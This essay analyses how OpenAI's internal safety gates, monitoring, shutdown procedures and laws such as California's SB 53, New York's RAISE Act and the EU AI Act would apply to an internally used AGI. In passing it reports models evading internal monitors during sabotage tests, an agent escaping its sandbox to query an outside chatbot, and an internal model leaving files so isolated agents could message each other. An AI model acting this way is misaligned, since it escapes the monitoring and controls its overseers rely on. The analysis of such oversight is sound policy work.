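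GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, was below High for self-improvement. This follows from its successor's system card (safety report), quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and described it as the first such model it was "deploying externally". GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since September, so it can't have reached that level. According to OpenAI, none of the GPT-5.6 models had either. An unreleased model could have reached High earlier, since OpenAI's statement covers only models deployed externally.

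A system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work would very likely be at least as useful to a researcher as a mid-career engineer, so it should be rated High. It is less clear whether it would be rated Critical, because a system could be better than people at most jobs without being better at AI research.

If a model reaches the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 text, pointed out that the company had not yet specified any.

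Astra was the first real test of this rule. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, some of Astra's training and testing was running under stricter security, while a significant number of other jobs remained on hold. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after reaching its conclusion. The company slowed down but did not stop all development, and it decided for itself when the new safeguards were good enough.

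OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI was still working on such rules. The revised framework does not appear to be public yet, and the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra still used the existing levels.

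### Moving a model from the sandbox to the staff

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an environment cut off from the internet. Internal deployment begins when staff use it outside that environment. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Before internal deployment, the company tests whether the model evades safety restrictions. It also replays old records of staff programming work to see how the model would have behaved. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) describes this alignment evaluation as "blocking", so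 a model that fails should not reach staff.

The system in the test case would therefore get its most important check when OpenAI let it out of the sandbox, whether or not the company planned to sell it. None of these tests compares the system with human workers, so OpenAI could approve an AGI for internal use without anyone asking whether it was one.

After that, OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring, which covers everything its most advanced models do internally. But monitoring is getting harder. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told it to commit sabotage, and according to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this in some tests. Horne cites a TechCrunch report that Astra uses a technique called opaque recurrence, which can make its reasoning harder to follow. An AGI would probably be even better at hiding its actions if it tried.

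OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but deciding to give the order can take much longer. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the sandbox and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that it took two and a half hours to stop the work. In August, OpenAI had described a rule that staff should pause suspicious activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If that rule covered this alarm, they far exceeded the limit.

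### Who inside OpenAI can stop the work

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations under the Preparedness Framework. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides, so Altman could approve internal use of a system against the group's advice. The board can reverse that decision.

The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions for the OpenAI Foundation. Under the company's 2025 undertakings to Delaware and California, the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release. An internal AGI would have no release to halt, so the committee would have to use its more general power to require safeguards, which covers development as well as deployment. It could plausibly order OpenAI to put the system back in its sandbox or stop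 training it, but the undertakings don't explicitly include these measures, and a chief executive who disagreed could dispute the order.

So far, the known pauses have been management's own decisions. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after the agent reached the chatbot. OpenAI also says it paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents, then rebuilt its safeguards. These pauses are good evidence that the company will interrupt internal work when something has visibly gone wrong, but weaker evidence that it would stop a system that was working well and speeding up its research.

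It is also unclear how much staff support the framework has. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI's flagship models should easily exceed the computing threshold. 100,000 processors, roughly the number used for Astra, would reach it in less than 12 days if each did 10^15 useful operations a second.

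The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping its developer's control. A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks, including those from internal use. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

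OpenAI would therefore have to give California a summary of the risks from the system in the test case, but it could leave out that the system outperformed people at most work. The public wouldn't see the summary, because the law exempts it from public-records requests. OpenAI would have to publish a report on the model itself only when it made the model available to others.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code, seems to interpret internal use narrowly. Under it, OpenAI assesses released models, "and in some cases" internal ones, for the risk that a model gets around oversight. SB 53 names that risk as one example of what can go wrong internally, but an employee could also use an unrestricted internal model to design a weapon. OpenAI may well assess the weapon risk under its separate Preparedness Framework, but the *Frontier Governance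 Framework* doesn't clearly commit OpenAI to doing so.

Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. An incident can qualify even if no one is hurt, if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. That could easily apply to an internal AGI, but the July break-in at Hugging Face shows how much room there is for argument. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI didn't plan to release. It left files in a software service so that supposedly isolated agents could pass messages to each other. Lawyers would have to work out whether that counts as deceiving OpenAI or only as evading its controls.

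SB 53 doesn't give any official the power to stop a model. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI takes in that much in about 13 minutes, based on the $40 billion in annualised revenue that eWeek reported this summer. The whistleblower protection may matter more, because it covers staff who work on these risks and report a serious danger. They might be the only people able to tell the state that a summary had left something out.

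### New York's RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act becomes enforceable on 1 January 2027, the day after Altman's deadline for an internal AGI. If OpenAI started using such a system this month, the law would not apply to it until January.

The final version of the act is close to California's, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's 15 days. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to receive reports. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

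The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm. The governor and legislature removed that ban before the law took effect, so New York, like California, will be able to punish OpenAI for failing to report on an internal AGI, but not for using one.

### The voluntary federal review

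At Astra's launch, Brockman said that the US government had reviewed the model and asked for no changes. The Next Web points out that the review is voluntary and, under its terms, expressly not a form of preclearance. OpenAI doesn't need the government's permission to release a model, let alone to use one internally.

A pre-release review also doesn't cover a system that OpenAI has no plans to release. OpenAI could still show it to government testers, and might want to if the system had military uses or attracted foreign spies. But the company would decide whether and when they saw it.

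An executive order that President Biden issued in 2023 would have covered the test case. It required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, along with the results of their safety tests, whether or not they had released the model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. OpenAI has agreed to follow the code of practice, which describes how to meet these requirements and calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life,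 including before release.

These duties apply to companies that put a model on the EU market. The act excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, and much of what an AI company would do with an internal AGI fits that description.

The act arguably applies anyway. Its introductory text exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are "not essential for providing a product or a service" to others. If OpenAI used the system to write the code and training data for the next ChatGPT, the exemption might not apply, because a product sold to Europeans would depend on the system. The same passage adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But introductory text can only help to interpret an EU law, not create duties. A company with good lawyers would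 probably win this argument, at least until the Commission or a court decided otherwise.

Europe's powers are much stronger than America's where they apply. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. But The Next Web notes that the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market, so it very likely couldn't inspect the system in the test case.

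### Laws and bills that use the word

None of these laws makes a duty depend on AGI or superintelligence. At least one federal statute, the defence authorisation act for 2026, does mention AGI. It requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI, whose work includes planning for systems that approach or achieve AGI. This provision places no duty on OpenAI.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, goes further. It would create a federal testing programme and bar companies from deploying advanced AI without taking part. It defines "artificial superintelligence" partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. That is closer to the Charter's definition of AGI than to the usual meaning of superintelligence, so a company's AGI could legally count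 as superintelligence under the bill. The bill does not appear to have passed, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

Some campaigners have gone to court instead. In November, a group of Californian nonprofits sued five AI developers, EconoTimes reported. The suit seeks to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems and from letting AI direct research into such systems. Of these efforts, only the lawsuit would directly stop internal work. The court wouldn't need to define AGI, because it would compare new systems with existing ones. But courts rarely order a whole industry to stop before any specific harm has occurred.

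### Would an AGI trigger work better?

The main advantage of a capability threshold is that testers can check it directly, as Astra's cybersecurity rating shows. The question in August was whether the model could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them by itself. Testers can set up such systems and see whether the attacks work, without having to decide which humans to compare Astra with or whether nursing counts as part of the economy.

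A threshold also makes it easier to be cautious. OpenAI's policy is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if the company can't rule that out, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra. The same policy would be awkward for AGI, because nobody can rule out that Astra already meets the loosest reading of the Charter definition. Every duty that depended on AGI would then apply now, to a model that still fails ordinary office tasks.

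Some thresholds, however, are almost as vague as the Charter. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for loss of control, and the highest comes close to a definition of AGI. A tier 3 model outperforms the best human experts at most complex projects and works by itself for long periods. It can also evade control in ways that monitoring can't reliably detect. An AGI could fall short of this tier because it was better than ordinary workers but not the leading experts, or because its reasoning was easy to read. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

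The more serious objection to thresholds is that they could miss a system that is good at almost everything but not dangerous in any of the listed ways. Suppose OpenAI trained a model that outperformed professionals at law, accounting, teaching, sales and administration, but was mediocre at coding and weak in biology. It might meet the Charter definition on the loosest reading while staying below High in all three categories. It could still put millions of people out of work or give whoever controlled it great political influence. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for job loss or political influence, and OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory.

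For now, the gap is mostly theoretical, because OpenAI's models have developed in the opposite way. GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two categories, but it didn't meet Epoch AI's standard for an ordinary employee. An AI company has strong reasons to train its models on code and research first, so its models will probably cross these thresholds well before they count as AGI on any demanding reading of the definition.

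The number of copies is a more immediate problem, because a company's power depends on how many copies of a model it can run as well as on how good each one is. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. The legal thresholds count only the computing power used to train the model, so they don't distinguish ten copies from ten million. The Preparedness Framework does better, because its Critical level for self-improvement can depend on how fast the company's research is actually going.

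Computing power is also becoming a worse guide to ability, since developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Suppose a system takes 10^27 operations to train in 2026, and the number needed for the same ability falls by two-thirds each year. By 2029 it would take about 4 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold. SB 53 allows for this by requiring a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

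OpenAI has proposed more general limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, AI developers would agree on a series of limits and show that their safeguards worked before passing each one. One measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity tends to improve as a model gets better overall, so a limit based on it could apply to a model that is good at legal work but can't hack. But perplexity doesn't show what a model has become good at, and OpenAI hasn't specified where the limits would be.

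Adding AGI to the list of triggers would formally close the gap, but OpenAI would usually be the first to know that it had such a system, and it could avoid the duty by choosing a stricter reading of the definition or by never making a finding. A rule that compares a new model with the company's last one is harder to avoid. Delaney and colleagues propose a rule of this kind, which would require a risk report for each substantially more capable internal model. "Substantially" is also vague, but OpenAI already measures how much better each model is than the last, and it would have to report on an internal AGI even if no one called it AGI.
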